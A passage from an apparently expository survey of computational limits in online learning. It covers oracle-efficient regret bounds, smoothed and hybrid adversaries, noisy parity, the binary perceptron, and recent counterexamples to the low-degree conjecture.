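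Much of the difficulty disappears if the learner knows all the inputs in advance, though not the labels, because it can query the right places from the start. With thresholds in an unknown order, it picks two random inputs whose labels are still undecided and asks the oracle for a rule that labels one 0 and the other 1. With constant probability, the returned rule assigns each label to at least a third of the undecided inputs. The learner predicts with that rule until it makes a mistake. The mistake determines the labels of a constant fraction of those inputs, and the learner then draws a new pair. In total it makes on the order of log T mistakes and log T calls. For general classes, however, a deterministic learner that makes fewer than T/2 calls can be forced to make 2^d − 1 mistakes, even when it knows the inputs.

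### Pruning the mistake schedules

The first section's reduction from agnostic to realizable data runs Hedge over mistake schedules. Each schedule lists at most M rounds in which an expert reverses the base learner's prediction. There are about T^M schedules, and M = 2^(O(d)) for an ERM-based learner, so the number of oracle calls grows as T^(2^(O(d))).

Attias and colleagues reduce this to order T^(v+1) calls, where v is the VC dimension, without changing the order of the regret. They group the schedules by the labels that they have produced so far. All schedules in a group have the same past loss, so one stored weight can stand for the whole group. If a list of labels has departed from the base learner k times in t rounds and has loss $L_t$, its weight is

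$$\left[\binom{T-t}{0}+\binom{T-t}{1}+\cdots+\binom{T-t}{M-k}\right]e^{-\eta L_t}.$$

The bracket counts the ways to place the remaining reversals in the remaining rounds. With three rounds and M = 1, there are four schedules: no reversal, or one in round 1, 2 or 3. After the first round, three schedules have followed the base learner and one has reversed it, so the learner stores two lists with counts 3 and 1.

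Grouping alone would still leave too many lists, most of which no hypothesis in the class can produce. Before extending a list by a 0 or a 1, the learner asks the oracle whether any hypothesis fits the longer list, and drops the extension if none does. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $v$ can label $t$ inputs in at most $\binom{t}{0}+\cdots+\binom{t}{v}$ ways, so the learner never stores more lists than that.

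For 1,000 thresholds on 1,000 points, the best base learner makes at most 9 mistakes. Over 1,000 rounds this gives about 2.7 × 10^21 schedules, but the points have at most 1,001 possible labellings. Hedge could run directly over the 1,000 thresholds, but the same count applies to infinite classes. The regret proof still holds after pruning, because dropping a list can only lower the normaliser, which tightens the upper bound on the learner's loss, and the best hypothesis's own list always remains. The regret is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12 TM\ln(eT/M)}$.

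The regret thus depends on the Littlestone dimension, through M, while the growth in oracle calls depends on the VC dimension. Even so, T^(v+1) is 10^12 calls with v = 1 and a million rounds.

### Fewer calls

A learner can make fewer calls if it accepts more regret. For any c between 0 and 1, Attias and colleagues learn from a random subsample of the rounds and achieve regret of order T^(1−c/2), leaving out factors for the dimension and logarithms, with order T^(1+cv) calls. With v = 1, c = 1/2 and a million rounds, the regret is about 32,000 with a billion calls, while the full method has a regret of about 1,000 with a trillion calls.

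They also prove a lower bound for learners that make at most Q calls. It applies even to classes of Littlestone dimension 1, where each rule assigns 1 to one block of inputs and 0 to everything else. The adversary takes a pair of blocks that the learner has never queried and presents new inputs from them, labelling one block 1 and the other 0. Without a call, the learner cannot tell which block an input belongs to, so it is wrong half the time. After each call, the adversary moves to a new pair.

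There are at most Q + 1 pairs. The best rule picks the block with the most 1s, and so gets at least a fraction 1/(Q + 1) of all the 1s right, along with all the 0s. About half the labels are 1s, so the regret is at least

$$\frac{T}{2(Q+1)} - \frac{Q}{2}.$$

Over a million rounds, a learner with 10 calls has regret of at least 45,000, and one with 100 calls at least 4,900. If the number of calls Q grows more slowly than √T, where T is the number of rounds, the regret is of order T/Q, which is more than √T. With a fixed number of calls, regret is proportional to T.

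These bounds count only oracle calls, not the computation between them, whereas Hazan and Koren count all computation, so neither result implies the other. For classes of dimension 1, regret of order √T needs at least order √T calls, but the best known method uses T². Attias and colleagues expect that closing this gap will require new ideas, possibly an agnostic learner that does not go through the realizable case.

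### Linear losses and one call per round

Optimisation oracles have a different limit when the experts are the points of a convex set and the losses are linear. The usual method, online gradient descent, takes a step against the latest gradient and then projects back to the nearest point of the set. Projection can be slow, so online Frank–Wolfe methods replace it with a call to an oracle that minimises a linear function over the set. For some sets of matrices, this call requires computing only one pair of singular vectors. With one call per round, Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale obtained regret of order T^(3/4) in 2012, compared with √T for online gradient descent.

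Sinha (2026), in *Online Frank-Wolfe Cannot Beat $T^{3/4}$*, proves that no deterministic learner can improve on this order with a constant number of calls per round, if its guarantee must hold in every dimension. With gradients of length at most G, a set of diameter D and b calls between decisions, the regret is at least

$$2^{-1/4}\, G D\, b^{-1/4}\, T^{3/4}$$

for some set and some sequence of losses. With G = D = b = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this is 841. The best upper bound for one call per round is 1,755, and gradient descent with projection guarantees 100. Sixteen calls per round instead of one only halve the lower bound.

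As before, the proof keeps the best choice out of the learner's reach. The corners of the set lie along a path. Any query built from past gradients and past answers has the same value at all sufficiently late corners, and the oracle breaks this tie by returning the earliest, so each call reaches at most one new corner. In every round, the loss is zero on all corners the learner could have reached and negative on later ones. The learner cannot guess a point further along, because it knows the set only through the oracle and must never play a point outside it. The last corner therefore has a lower loss than the learner in every round.

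The construction uses more than 2b(T − 1) dimensions, so its lower bound does not contradict the √T regret bound for follow the perturbed leader, which grows with the dimension. Sinha does not cover randomised learners that send the oracle arbitrary queries, so a randomised method could conceivably do better in every dimension. The oracle's choice among tied corners is a smaller limitation, because a variant with no ties gives a lower bound of ¾GDT^(3/4) for one-call methods that fix their coefficients in advance and give the newest gradient some weight.

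### Memory

Exponential weights also stores N weights. In 2022 Vaidehi Srinivas, David Woodruff, Ziyu Xu and Samson Zhou proved that achieving an average regret of ε over T rounds requires memory of order N/(ε²T), even when the learner can read all the losses in each round.

A rough calculation explains the formula. It takes about 1/ε² rounds to recognise an expert that is better than the others by ε, so a learner that can store S experts can test about ε²T batches of S experts in T rounds. These batches must cover all N experts, so S must be at least about N/(ε²T). With N = 2^40, a million rounds and ε = 0.1, the learner must store about 10^8 numbers instead of 10^12. At the smallest ε Hedge can achieve, about √(ln N/T), it must store about N/ln N, or 4 × 10^10, which is only about 28 times fewer than N.

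Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein nearly matched this bound in 2023 for losses that the adversary fixes in advance. They also showed that memory of about √N is necessary and sufficient for vanishing regret against an adversary who sees the learner's past choices. Hazan and Koren's algorithm also stores about √N experts, in its sample and its lists of leaders, but its oracle uses the full record of the adversary's actions.

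## When the inputs are random: online learning as cheap as ordinary learning

Hazan and Koren's √N lower bound depends on an adversary choosing both the inputs and the losses. If the learner can find out what the inputs will be like, one oracle call per round can be enough, even when an adversary still chooses the losses.

### Inputs known in advance

In transductive online learning, the learner receives all T unlabeled inputs at the start, and an adversary then reveals the labels one at a time. *From Batch to Transductive Online Learning* (Kakade and Kalai, 2006) showed how to turn any efficient learner for independent random examples into an efficient online learner for this setting, with regret of order T^(3/4).

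The list makes even an infinite class of finite VC dimension behave like a finite one. For example, a class of VC dimension 5 can label 1,000 given inputs in at most 8.3 × 10^12 ways. The inputs on the list also form a separating set, because two rules that agree on all of them are interchangeable. The learner can therefore attach its random noise to the inputs. Syrgkanis and his colleagues used this method in 2016.

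A learner that lacks the list but can draw extra inputs from the same distribution can invent a future. Random playout, a technique that Rakhlin and colleagues introduced in 2012, takes three steps for yes-or-no rules:

1. Draw imaginary inputs for all the remaining rounds, and give each one a random reward of +2 or −2 for the label 1.
2. Score each rule by its rewards minus its past mistakes. With two oracle calls, find the best score among the rules that label the current input 1 and the best among those that label it 0.
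3. Predict the label with the higher score, and toss a coin if they tie.

This algorithm is follow the perturbed leader with fake examples at imagined future inputs. For a class of finite VC dimension, its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016) also relied on access to the input distribution, for learners with bandit feedback.

### An unknown distribution

Extra inputs are often unavailable. Lazaric and Munos introduced the hybrid setting in 2009, in which the inputs are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, while an adversary who sees each input and the whole history chooses the losses. They achieved regret of order √(Td log T) for VC dimension d, but their algorithm is inefficient because it works through a long list of representative rules.

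Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2024) gave the first efficient method in *Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Unknown Distribution*. It divides the rounds into epochs and runs random playout with inputs from earlier epochs in place of imaginary ones. This is difficult because the adversary has also seen those inputs and can choose losses based on them. Against such an adversary, the method's regret over T rounds is of order T^(3/4). If each loss may depend only on the current input, the regret is of order √T. For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and √T is 1,000. *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (2026) improved the rate by requiring the adversary's labels to come from a fixed class of functions.

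Buzaglo and Hazan need no such restriction. In round t, their learner draws a fresh standard Gaussian number $G_s$ for every past input $X_s$. With one oracle call it finds the rule h that minimises

$$\sum_{s<t}\big[\ell_s(h(X_s)) - \gamma\, G_s\, h(X_s)\big], \qquad \gamma = 4\sqrt{\ln T},$$

where $\ell_s$ gives the losses of the labels 0 and 1 in round s. The learner gives the current input the label that this rule assigns to it. For N rules the expected regret is of order √(T log N) log² T. For an infinite class of VC dimension d, it is of order √(Td), up to logarithmic factors.

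If two rules differ on k past inputs, their noise differs by about γ√k. This spreads out the scores of rules that often disagree, so a single loss rarely changes which of them leads. Rules that seldom disagree get almost the same noise, but confusing them does little harm because they will seldom disagree on new inputs either.

### Why near-leaders rarely disagree

The proof makes this intuition precise with two definitions. A near-leader is a rule whose noisy total is within some margin r of the lowest. The disagreement region is the set of inputs that at least two near-leaders label differently.

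The current round's losses affect the learner's stability only if the best rule that labels the input 1 and the best rule that labels it 0 are nearly tied, which puts the input in the disagreement region. The regret is therefore at most 2γ plus a sum over rounds, where each round contributes about 0.8γ times the probability that a fresh input lands in the region, averaged over margins r up to a few times γ.

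**Past inputs.** Fix all the noise except that on one past input. The two labels are nearly tied there only if the remaining Gaussian number falls in an interval of width 2r/γ. At such an input the leader's label follows the noise, and N rules cannot fit random noise on many inputs at once. The expected number of the n past inputs in the region is at most

$$2\, e^{r^2/(2\gamma^2)}\sqrt{n \ln N}.$$

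With 2^100 rules, a million past inputs and a small margin, this is about 17,000, or 1.7 percent of the inputs.

The region depends on the past inputs, because the adversary saw each one before setting its losses. The share of past inputs inside it therefore can't simply be used to estimate the probability that a new input falls there, as it could for a region fixed in advance. Buzaglo and Hazan get around this by finding inputs that can be left out when working out the region, namely those outside it where the noise opposes the leader's label by more than any loss could make up. A rule that lost at most r to the leader inside the region, and outside it differed from the leader only on some of these inputs, would gain from every such difference and so be a near-leader. But near-leaders all agree outside the region, so no such rule exists.

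The set of near-leaders therefore does not depend on the inputs left out, so those inputs can serve as a test sample. If the region were large, some of them would have landed in it. With a million rounds, the noise opposes any fixed rule's label this strongly on about 47 percent of inputs, so the sample is large. The adversary's losses on inputs inside the region may still depend on the test sample, but the noise there is much larger than the losses and mostly hides this dependence. The region's probability is of order log n · √(log N / n), and summing over rounds gives the theorem.

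The logarithmic factors are large at realistic horizons. Even with a constant of 1, the bound for 2^100 rules exceeds T until about four million rounds. If those rules have VC dimension 100, the largest possible, the bound of Wu and colleagues is √(100 log T) T^(3/4), again with a constant of 1, and it stays below the first bound until about eight million rounds. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem establishes only the order of growth.

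Buzaglo and Hazan also treat contextual bandits, in which each rule picks one of K actions for every input and the learner sees the result only of the action it takes. Their learner tries random actions on a small fraction of rounds and turns each trial into a yes-or-no example of whether a given rule would have chosen that action. The regret is of order $K^{2/3}T^{2/3}(\log N)^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the previous bound for an efficient algorithm with an unknown distribution grew as $T^{4/5}$.

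### Smoothed inputs

Smoothed online learning, which Nika Haghtalab and colleagues developed from 2020, weakens the assumption that inputs are independent. The adversary chooses a distribution for each input and may use the whole history, but that distribution can make no event more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under one fixed distribution μ, the base measure. The inputs are independent draws from μ when σ = 1, and the adversary becomes unrestricted as σ approaches 0.

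Let μ be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let σ = 0.1. The adversary can confine each input to any interval of length 0.1, but cannot pick a single point. When the learner uses threshold rules, an unrestricted adversary can always choose a point whose label the earlier examples don't determine. A smoothed adversary soon cannot do so reliably, because once the interval of undetermined points is 0.001 long, the next input falls inside it with probability at most 1 percent.

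In 2022 Adam Block and colleagues, and separately Haghtalab and colleagues, gave oracle-efficient algorithms for this setting that required the learner to be able to sample from μ. Block, Rakhlin and Shetty removed this requirement in 2024 for the case where some rule in the class predicts every label correctly. Moïse Blanchard removed it for arbitrary labels in 2025, but with an inefficient algorithm.

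Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, achieve both. Their algorithm is almost the same as Buzaglo and Hazan's, but its noise has a fixed size, so the learner doesn't need to know μ, σ or T. Its regret is of order d√(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Inputs | Method | Regret | Oracle calls per round |
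|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, unknown distribution | Lazaric and Munos | √(dT) | inefficient |
| Independent, unknown distribution | Wu and colleagues | √d T^(3/4) | 2 |
| Independent, unknown distribution | Buzaglo and Hazan | √(dT) | 1 |
| Smoothed, unknown base measure | Blanchard | √(dT/σ) | inefficient |
| Smoothed, unknown base measure | Voitovych and colleagues | d√(T/σ) | 1 |

The two teams worked independently. Both report that GPT-6 Astra proposed a central idea, on September 6 and 7, 2026, and that they checked the proofs themselves.

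### A mixture that nobody runs

The disagreement argument depends on independent inputs, so Voitovych and colleagues compare their learner with exponential weights instead. They choose M representative rules, where ln M is of order d log(T/σ), such that every rule in the class nearly matches some representative on the data. If S(f) is the noisy score of rule f, with higher scores better, the perturbed leader maximises S(f), while exponential weights with learning rate 1 gives f a weight proportional to exp(S(f)). Over the representatives, the logarithm of the normaliser is close to the maximum:

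$$\max_f S(f) \;\le\; \ln \sum_f e^{S(f)} \;\le\; \max_f S(f) + \ln M.$$

The leader's label at a past input, averaged over the noise, is the derivative of the averaged maximum with respect to the loss at that input. The mixture's averaged forecast is the same derivative of the averaged log-normaliser. Because the averaged maximum and the averaged log-normaliser stay close and the noise is Gaussian, their derivatives are also close. Over all past inputs, the squared differences between the leader's averaged label and the mixture's averaged forecast sum to at most order (ln M)², regardless of the number of inputs.

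An adversary could aim for new inputs where the forecasts differ, but each such input joins the past data, on which the differences must be small, and the cap on density limits how many times the forecasts can differ substantially on a new input. Over T rounds the forecasts differ by at most order d√(T/σ) in total. The mixture's regret is only of order √(dT/σ), because the Gaussian noise keeps its weights stable even at a constant learning rate. The extra factor √d therefore comes from bounding the difference between the forecasts. Exponential weights appears only in the proof, and the learner never computes a normaliser.

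Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, study log loss with smoothed inputs and labels drawn from some hypothesis in the class. In each epoch, their learner builds a finite set of representatives from the past inputs, adds a small uniform share to each one's forecast so that no probability is near zero, and runs a Bayesian mixture over the set. The regret is of order √(dT/σ) for a class with about d parameters. They prove that such a rate is essentially unavoidable for some natural classes, although faster rates are possible when the learner knows the base measure μ. For a finite class of N hypotheses, the plain mixture already has regret at most ln N on any inputs, so this method is unnecessary. The method is computationally inefficient because the number of representatives grows exponentially with d.

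### What the oracle has to do

One call per round is still more work than ordinary learning, which can call the oracle once at the end. Each call also includes all the examples so far, so a million rounds require passing about 5 × 10^11 weighted examples to the oracle. For rules with real-valued predictions, Voitovych and colleagues average t separate solutions in round t, while Buzaglo and Hazan leave the real-valued case open.

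The noise can also make the optimisation harder than the original problem. With γ = 15, the noise determines which label the optimiser should favour on at least 95 percent of the past inputs. With the fixed noise of Voitovych and colleagues, it reverses about 16 percent of the labels. If the true rule is a parity and every label is correct, Gaussian elimination finds the parity quickly. An optimiser given only the perturbed data has to find it with about one label in six reversed, and no fast method is known for that. Disjunctions are also easy to fit to clean labels but NP-hard to fit to noisy ones.

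The optimisation need not be exact. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, proves a version of Buzaglo and Hazan's bound that holds with high probability even if each answer falls short of the best weighted score by up to 1. But this tolerance is tiny relative to the weights, whose absolute values add up to about 12 million after a million rounds. Standard methods for training neural networks do not guarantee this accuracy.

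Okoroafor also shows that relying on an oracle can increase the amount of data a learner needs. A risk score is multicalibrated if, within every group in a large class, it is accurate on average at each value it takes. For a class of groups with VC dimension 10,000 and an error of 0.01, a learner that makes polynomially many oracle calls needs on the order of 10^10 samples, while one with unlimited computation needs about 10^8, ignoring constants and logarithms. The hard classes contain exponentially many random decoys, which the oracle can return in place of the few informative rules. This lower bound assumes that the learner can access the class only through the oracle, so it does not show that any explicitly described class is hard.

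### Learners that shape their own inputs

Inputs are not independent when the learner influences them, as when a recommender system changes what its users look at or a trading program moves the prices it later observes. Selecting rounds can also break independence. Okoroafor notes that running the learner only on rounds picked out by its own forecasts fails for this reason.

Voitovych and colleagues use feedback of this kind to motivate the smoothed model, which does let inputs depend on the learner's past decisions. But a single base measure μ has to cover every distribution that can arise. If the history determines the next input exactly, μ must give that input a probability of at least σ, so at most 1/σ different inputs can occur. With m possible inputs, σ = 1/m always works, and the regret bound becomes d√(mT). This bound is useful only when T is much larger than d²m, and m is about 10^9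 for a robot whose state takes 30 bits to describe.

Regret is also an incomplete measure for such a learner, because it compares the learner with other rules on the inputs that actually occurred, although another rule would have led to different ones. For example, it doesn't count the skids that a driving policy would have avoided by braking early.

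## Noisy parities and planted signals: where matching the Bayes-optimal predictor seems infeasible

Computing the exact average over monotone disjunctions is #P-hard, but a learner can predict almost as well without it. For some other problems, nobody knows any fast predictor that comes close to the mixture's accuracy, even when the data contain enough information to predict well. A range of data sizes where this happens is called a statistical-computational gap.

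### Parity with noise

In the parity with noise problem, each input is a uniformly random string of n bits. Its label indicates whether an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1, with a fixed probability of being wrong, such as 10 percent.

With n = 1,000 there are 2^1000 parities. A wrong prediction reduces a parity's weight in the mixture by a factor of nine relative to a correct one. The true parity disagrees with about 10 percent of the labels, and every other parity disagrees with about half. A label with 10 percent noise carries 0.531 bits of information about the secret subset, and identifying one parity takes 1,000 bits, so the true parity starts to dominate the mixture after about 1,900 examples. Over any number of rounds, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the true parity by at most 1,000 ln 2, or 693 nats. A learner that always forecasts 1/2 has a log loss about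 368,000 nats higher than the true parity's over a million rounds.

Without noise, each label is a linear equation, modulo 2, in 1,000 unknown bits that record which variables belong to the subset. Gaussian elimination solves these equations in about 10^9 steps, using slightly more than 1,000 examples. It adds equations together to cancel unknowns, which also adds up their errors. The sum of k labels is correct with probability (1 + 0.8^k)/2, which is 0.9 for one label and 0.55 for ten. Solving for one unknown typically combines about 500 equations, so the result is correct with a probability only about 10^−49 above 1/2. The probability that 1,000 randomly chosen examples all have correct labels is 0.9^1000, or about 10^−46.

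In 2000, Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a better method, which uses an enormous number of examples to cancel unknowns with few additions. For n = 1,000, the learner can divide the input into eight blocks of 125 bits. Among more than 2^125 examples, many agree on the whole first block, and adding two of these gives an equation with no unknowns from that block. After seven such stages, each equation is a sum of 128 original ones and is right with probability about 2 × 10^−13 above 1/2. This small advantage is enough to find the last 125 unknowns by testing all their combinations. The method needs more than 10^38 examples here, and its time and sample size grow as 2^(n/log n), up to constants in the exponent. A 2005 variant by Vadim Lyubashevsky needs only slightly more than n examples, but its running time grows as 2^(n/log log n).

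Aiming for only a slight advantage over guessing does not make the problem easier. Suppose a fast learner could predict noisy labels correctly 51 percent of the time, whatever the secret subset. To test whether variable 1 belongs to the subset, we can replace the first bit of every input with a fresh coin toss and keep the labels. If variable 1 is outside the subset, the labels still follow the same parity, and the learner is still right 51 percent of the time. If variable 1 is in the subset, the labels are independent of the altered inputs, and no learner can do better than 50 percent. About 40,000 predictions are enough to distinguish the two cases, so repeating the test for each variable would reveal the whole subset.

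### Next-symbol prediction

The same difficulty arises in predicting sequences from hidden Markov models. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, first prove a positive result. A predictor that sees only the last ℓ symbols, but knows the correct probabilities given those symbols, has an average error of at most I/ℓ relative to the best predictor that sees the entire past. Here I is the mutual information between the past and the future of the sequence, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or expected extra log loss.

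This is because when the distant past would have improved a forecast, the next symbol carries information about that past. The symbol then enters the window and helps with later forecasts. The total information available is I, so the errors over ℓ consecutive symbols add up to at most I.

For a hidden Markov model with n states, I is at most ln n, so with 1,000 states a window of 69 symbols keeps the average error to about 0.1 nats or less. This holds even if the effect of the starting state never fades. For example, if a model endlessly repeats a random 1,000-bit string, its output always depends on where in the string it started, but the last 30 bits are almost always enough to determine its current position.

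A learner can estimate the window probabilities by counting which symbols followed each earlier occurrence of the current window. For an alphabet of d symbols and windows of length ℓ, this takes a sequence of length d^(cℓ), for some constant c. There are 6 × 10^20 binary windows of length 69. By contrast, a model with 1,000 states and two symbols has only about a million parameters, and a learner with unlimited time needs an amount of data proportional to that number.

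Sharan and colleagues show that fast learners probably cannot close this gap. For small alphabets, they use a source that emits k random bits, then m noisy parities, each over its own secret subset of those bits, and then starts again. A hidden Markov model with 2^m(2k + m) + m states can produce this sequence, because its state has to record only the position and the running values of the m parities. For k = 1,000 and m = 10, this is about two million states. Predicting any of the ten parities better than chance means solving the noisy parity problem on 1,000 bits. In general, predicting a model with n states to within an average error of ε is as hard as noisy parity on a number of bits proportional to (log n)/ε.

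For large alphabets, the lower bound relies on a conjecture by Vitaly Feldman and colleagues about random constraint satisfaction problems. The source emits k random letters, each standing for a variable or its negation under a hidden true-or-false assignment, followed by several bits that depend on the letters' hidden values. The conjecture is that if any r − 1 hidden values in a group of letters look like independent coin tosses, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell such data from random data using substantially fewer than N^(r/2) groups, where N is the number of variables. If it is true, any predictor that runs in time polynomial in the alphabet size d needs d^(c log n/ε) observations, for some constant c. The number of observations the counting method needs has the same order of growth.

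Failing to match the best predictor can lower average accuracy only slightly. In the example with 1,000 random bits and ten parities, if the noise is 4 percent, a predictor that guesses the parities is about 0.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the best one. Sharan and colleagues infer that average error is a poor measure for tasks like following a narrative, where the long-range dependencies matter most. They also note that obscuring a few observations destroys the parities in their hard sequences. Sequences that remain predictable when some symbols are corrupted might need much less data.

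### The binary perceptron

In noisy parity, knowing part of the answer barely helps. In the teacher-student binary perceptron, a fast algorithm can predict fairly well but needs more data than the Bayesian mixture to predict perfectly.

The teacher is a vector w of n weights, each chosen at random to be 1 or −1. Each input x consists of n independent standard Gaussian numbers, and its label is the sign of the sum of w_i x_i. The student knows all of this except w. There are 2^n hypotheses and no noise, so the mixture gives equal weight to every vector that fits all the labels so far. The majority vote of these vectors has the fewest expected errors. Let α be the number of examples divided by n.

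Each label carries at most one bit, so finding w takes at least n examples. A simple count gives an upper limit. If a candidate's overlap with the teacher is q, meaning that the average of the products of their weights is q, the two disagree on a random input with probability arccos(q)/π. Let h be the binary entropy function, measured in bits. The expected number of candidates with overlap q that survive αn examples is about

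$$2^{\,n\left[h\left(\frac{1+q}{2}\right)\;+\;\alpha \log_2\left(1-\frac{\arccos q}{\pi}\right)\right]}.$$

When α is above about 1.45, the exponent is negative for every q below 1, so the teacher is almost certainly the only survivor. The true threshold is lower because a few unusual data sets with very many survivors raise the expected number. Physicists calculated in 1990 that the threshold is about 1.25, and Jean Barbier and colleagues proved the underlying formula in 2019. At that ratio, the error of the best possible prediction falls abruptly from about 19 percent to zero.

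The best fast method known for this model is approximate message passing (AMP). It keeps an estimate between −1 and 1 for each weight and repeats three steps:

1. For each example, calculate the sum that the current estimates predict and how far the label suggests moving it.
2. For each weight, add up these suggestions, each multiplied by the corresponding input, and turn the total into a new estimate.
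3. Subtract a correction for the effect that each estimate had on itself through the previous iteration.

An iteration takes about 3 million multiplications for 1,000 weights and 1,500 examples. For large n, two numbers describe its progress: the overlap q between the estimates and the teacher, and the strength r of the evidence about each weight. Let Z be a standard Gaussian variable and H(x) the probability that Z exceeds x. Each iteration replaces the old q by a new one, using

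$$r = \frac{\alpha}{\pi\sqrt{1-q}}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{e^{-qZ^2/2}}{H(\sqrt q\,Z)}\right], \qquad q_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}\,\tanh\!\left(r+\sqrt r\,Z\right).$$

AMP starts at q = 0, and q increases until it reaches a fixed point. The perfect value q = 1 is always a fixed point, but for α below about 1.49 there is also a smaller one, where AMP stops. The table gives the errors these equations imply in the large-n limit, scaled to 1,000 weights.

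| Examples | Best possible error | Error of AMP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23% | 23% |
| 1,240 | 19% | 19% |
| 1,300 | 0 | 18% |
| 1,480 | 0 | 12% |
| 1,520 | 0 | 0 |

Between about 1,250 and 1,490 examples, the data determine the teacher, but AMP cannot find it. The formula for the expected number of survivors suggests why. With 1,300 examples, very likely no other vector that agrees with the teacher on at least 975 of the 1,000 weights fits all the data. The teacher is therefore isolated, and a search that gradually improves its fit has nothing to indicate that the teacher is near. Nobody has proved that every fast algorithm fails in this range.

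### Evidence that a gap is real

If P = NP, finding the parity with the fewest disagreements would be easy, so a proof that noisy parity is intractable would also prove that P and NP differ. The evidence for intractability is therefore indirect. Part of it is that the known general methods still take close to exponential time despite a long search for faster ones. Researchers have had a strong incentive to find a fast method because cryptographers have built encryption and authentication schemes on noisy parity.

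A reduction shows that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another, as with the hidden Markov models. Reductions between problems with random data are hard to find because the converted instances must also have the right distribution. For example, *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody knows how to reduce refuting random formulas with four variables per clause to refuting those with three, when the number of clauses is a power of n with exponent slightly above 1.

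Other results rule out whole families of algorithms. In Michael Kearns's statistical query model, the learner sees no individual examples and can only ask for the average of a chosen function over the data, up to some tolerance. For any function with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2^n parities add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.001, at most a million parities can therefore shift the answer to a query by more than the tolerance. In the worst case, each answer rules out at most a million of the 10^301 parities on n = 1,000 bits, so the learner needs at least roughly 10^295 queries.

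This argument is just as strong without noise, when Gaussian elimination solves the problem, so it is little evidence that noisy parity in particular is hard. Even with noise, a problem that is hard in the statistical query model may be easy for other algorithms. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's method learns parities on the first log n · log log n bits in polynomial time despite noise, which no polynomial number of statistical queries can do.

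Researchers now often use the low-degree method instead. Suppose a learner must decide whether data come from pure noise Q or from a distribution P with a hidden signal. The low-degree advantage is the largest gap that a polynomial f of degree at most D can open between the two, measured in standard deviations:

$$\max_{\deg f\le D}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q f}}.$$

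The number of triangles in a graph, for example, is a polynomial of degree three in the variables that record which edges are present. In 2018, Samuel Hopkins conjectured that if the advantage stays bounded up to a degree slightly above log n, no polynomial-time test can reliably detect the signal, under three conditions. The pure-noise data must be uniform, relabelling the vertices must not change P, and the test must still work after a fixed fraction of the edges are replaced by coin tosses. The conjecture is attractive because the advantage is often easy to calculate, and for many natural problems the limit it predicts matches that of the best known algorithms.

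### Counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture

The conditions are there because some fast algorithms exploit structure that low-degree polynomials miss. Polynomials of degree proportional to n cannot distinguish random linear equations modulo 2 that have a common solution from unsolvable ones, but Gaussian elimination can. Lattice reduction, a method for finding short integer combinations of vectors, similarly exploits exact numbers. If a perceptron output the exact sum of the terms w_i x_i instead of its sign, lattice reduction could recover all n weights in polynomial time from one example with on the order of n² digits. Both methods fail when the equations or the sum contain a little noise.

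| Hidden structure | Fast method | Condition that the example violates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear equations with a common solution | Gaussian elimination | noise |
| Exact sums with ±1 weights | lattice reduction | noise |
| Codeword of an error-correcting code, with errors | decoding | symmetry |
| Noisy equations with specially chosen variables | polynomial-time algorithm | symmetry |
| Matrix with unusual eigenvalues | largest eigenvalue | uniform pure-noise data |
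| Values of a polynomial, shuffled and noisy | list decoding, time n^(O(log n)) | none |
| Graph built from low-degree polynomials | rank test, time n² | none |

The fourth row comes from *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) and is the closest to noisy parity. Each equation is a parity of a few variables with a random error. The sets of variables follow a design that makes the problem easy, although low-degree bounds suggest that solving such equations takes exponential time.

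Buhai and colleagues gave the first example that meets all three conditions. In their graphs, low-degree polynomials have no advantage at all up to a degree that is a power of n. Under a common generalisation of the conjecture, no test should then run much faster than exponentially in that degree. Their test takes far less time, n^(O(log n)), but this is still more than polynomial, so Hopkins's polynomial-time version remained open.

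*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refutes that version too. Each vertex of Mao's graph has a hidden point described by about log n bits. When one vertex is fixed, a polynomial modulo 2 in the bits of another vertex's point determines whether an edge joins the two. The polynomial has degree at most r, where r can be any whole number from 3 upwards. Every set of edges looks like independent coin tosses, up to a size proportional to (log n)^(r−1).

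The test chooses about log n vertices as anchors and √n others. For each of the others, it writes a column of all products of up to s of that vertex's edges to the anchors, where s is a small multiple of log n. In a graph with a planted signal, every entry in the column is a polynomial of degree at most rs in the vertex's hidden bits. The space of such polynomials has fewer dimensions than there are columns, so the columns must be linearly dependent. In a purely random graph, they are almost certainly independent. Gaussian elimination can check for dependence.

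The noise has little effect because each column depends on only about log n edges. With 50 anchors and 1 percent of the edges replaced, about 60 percent of the columns remain intact, which is enough to produce a dependence. Mao's proof requires the noise rate to be below some small constant.

Mao concludes that any repaired conjecture must also exclude algebraic structure that remains detectable after noise, and leaves open how to state such a condition naturally. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) shows that a stronger symmetry requirement is sufficient in one case. If the distributions are unchanged by every permutation of the individual coordinates, and the low-degree advantage vanishes up to a high enough degree, then no test of any kind can detect the signal after noise is added.

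All the counterexamples contain designed structure, and none gives a fast algorithm for parity with noise on uniformly random inputs or for the perceptron between its two thresholds. But they weaken any claim of hardness that rests only on a low-degree calculation. The case that noisy parity is hard rests mainly on the failure to find a fast algorithm. The case for the perceptron is weaker because it rests on the failure of AMP and other known methods over a fairly narrow range of data sizes.

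### Gaps between fast and slow online learners

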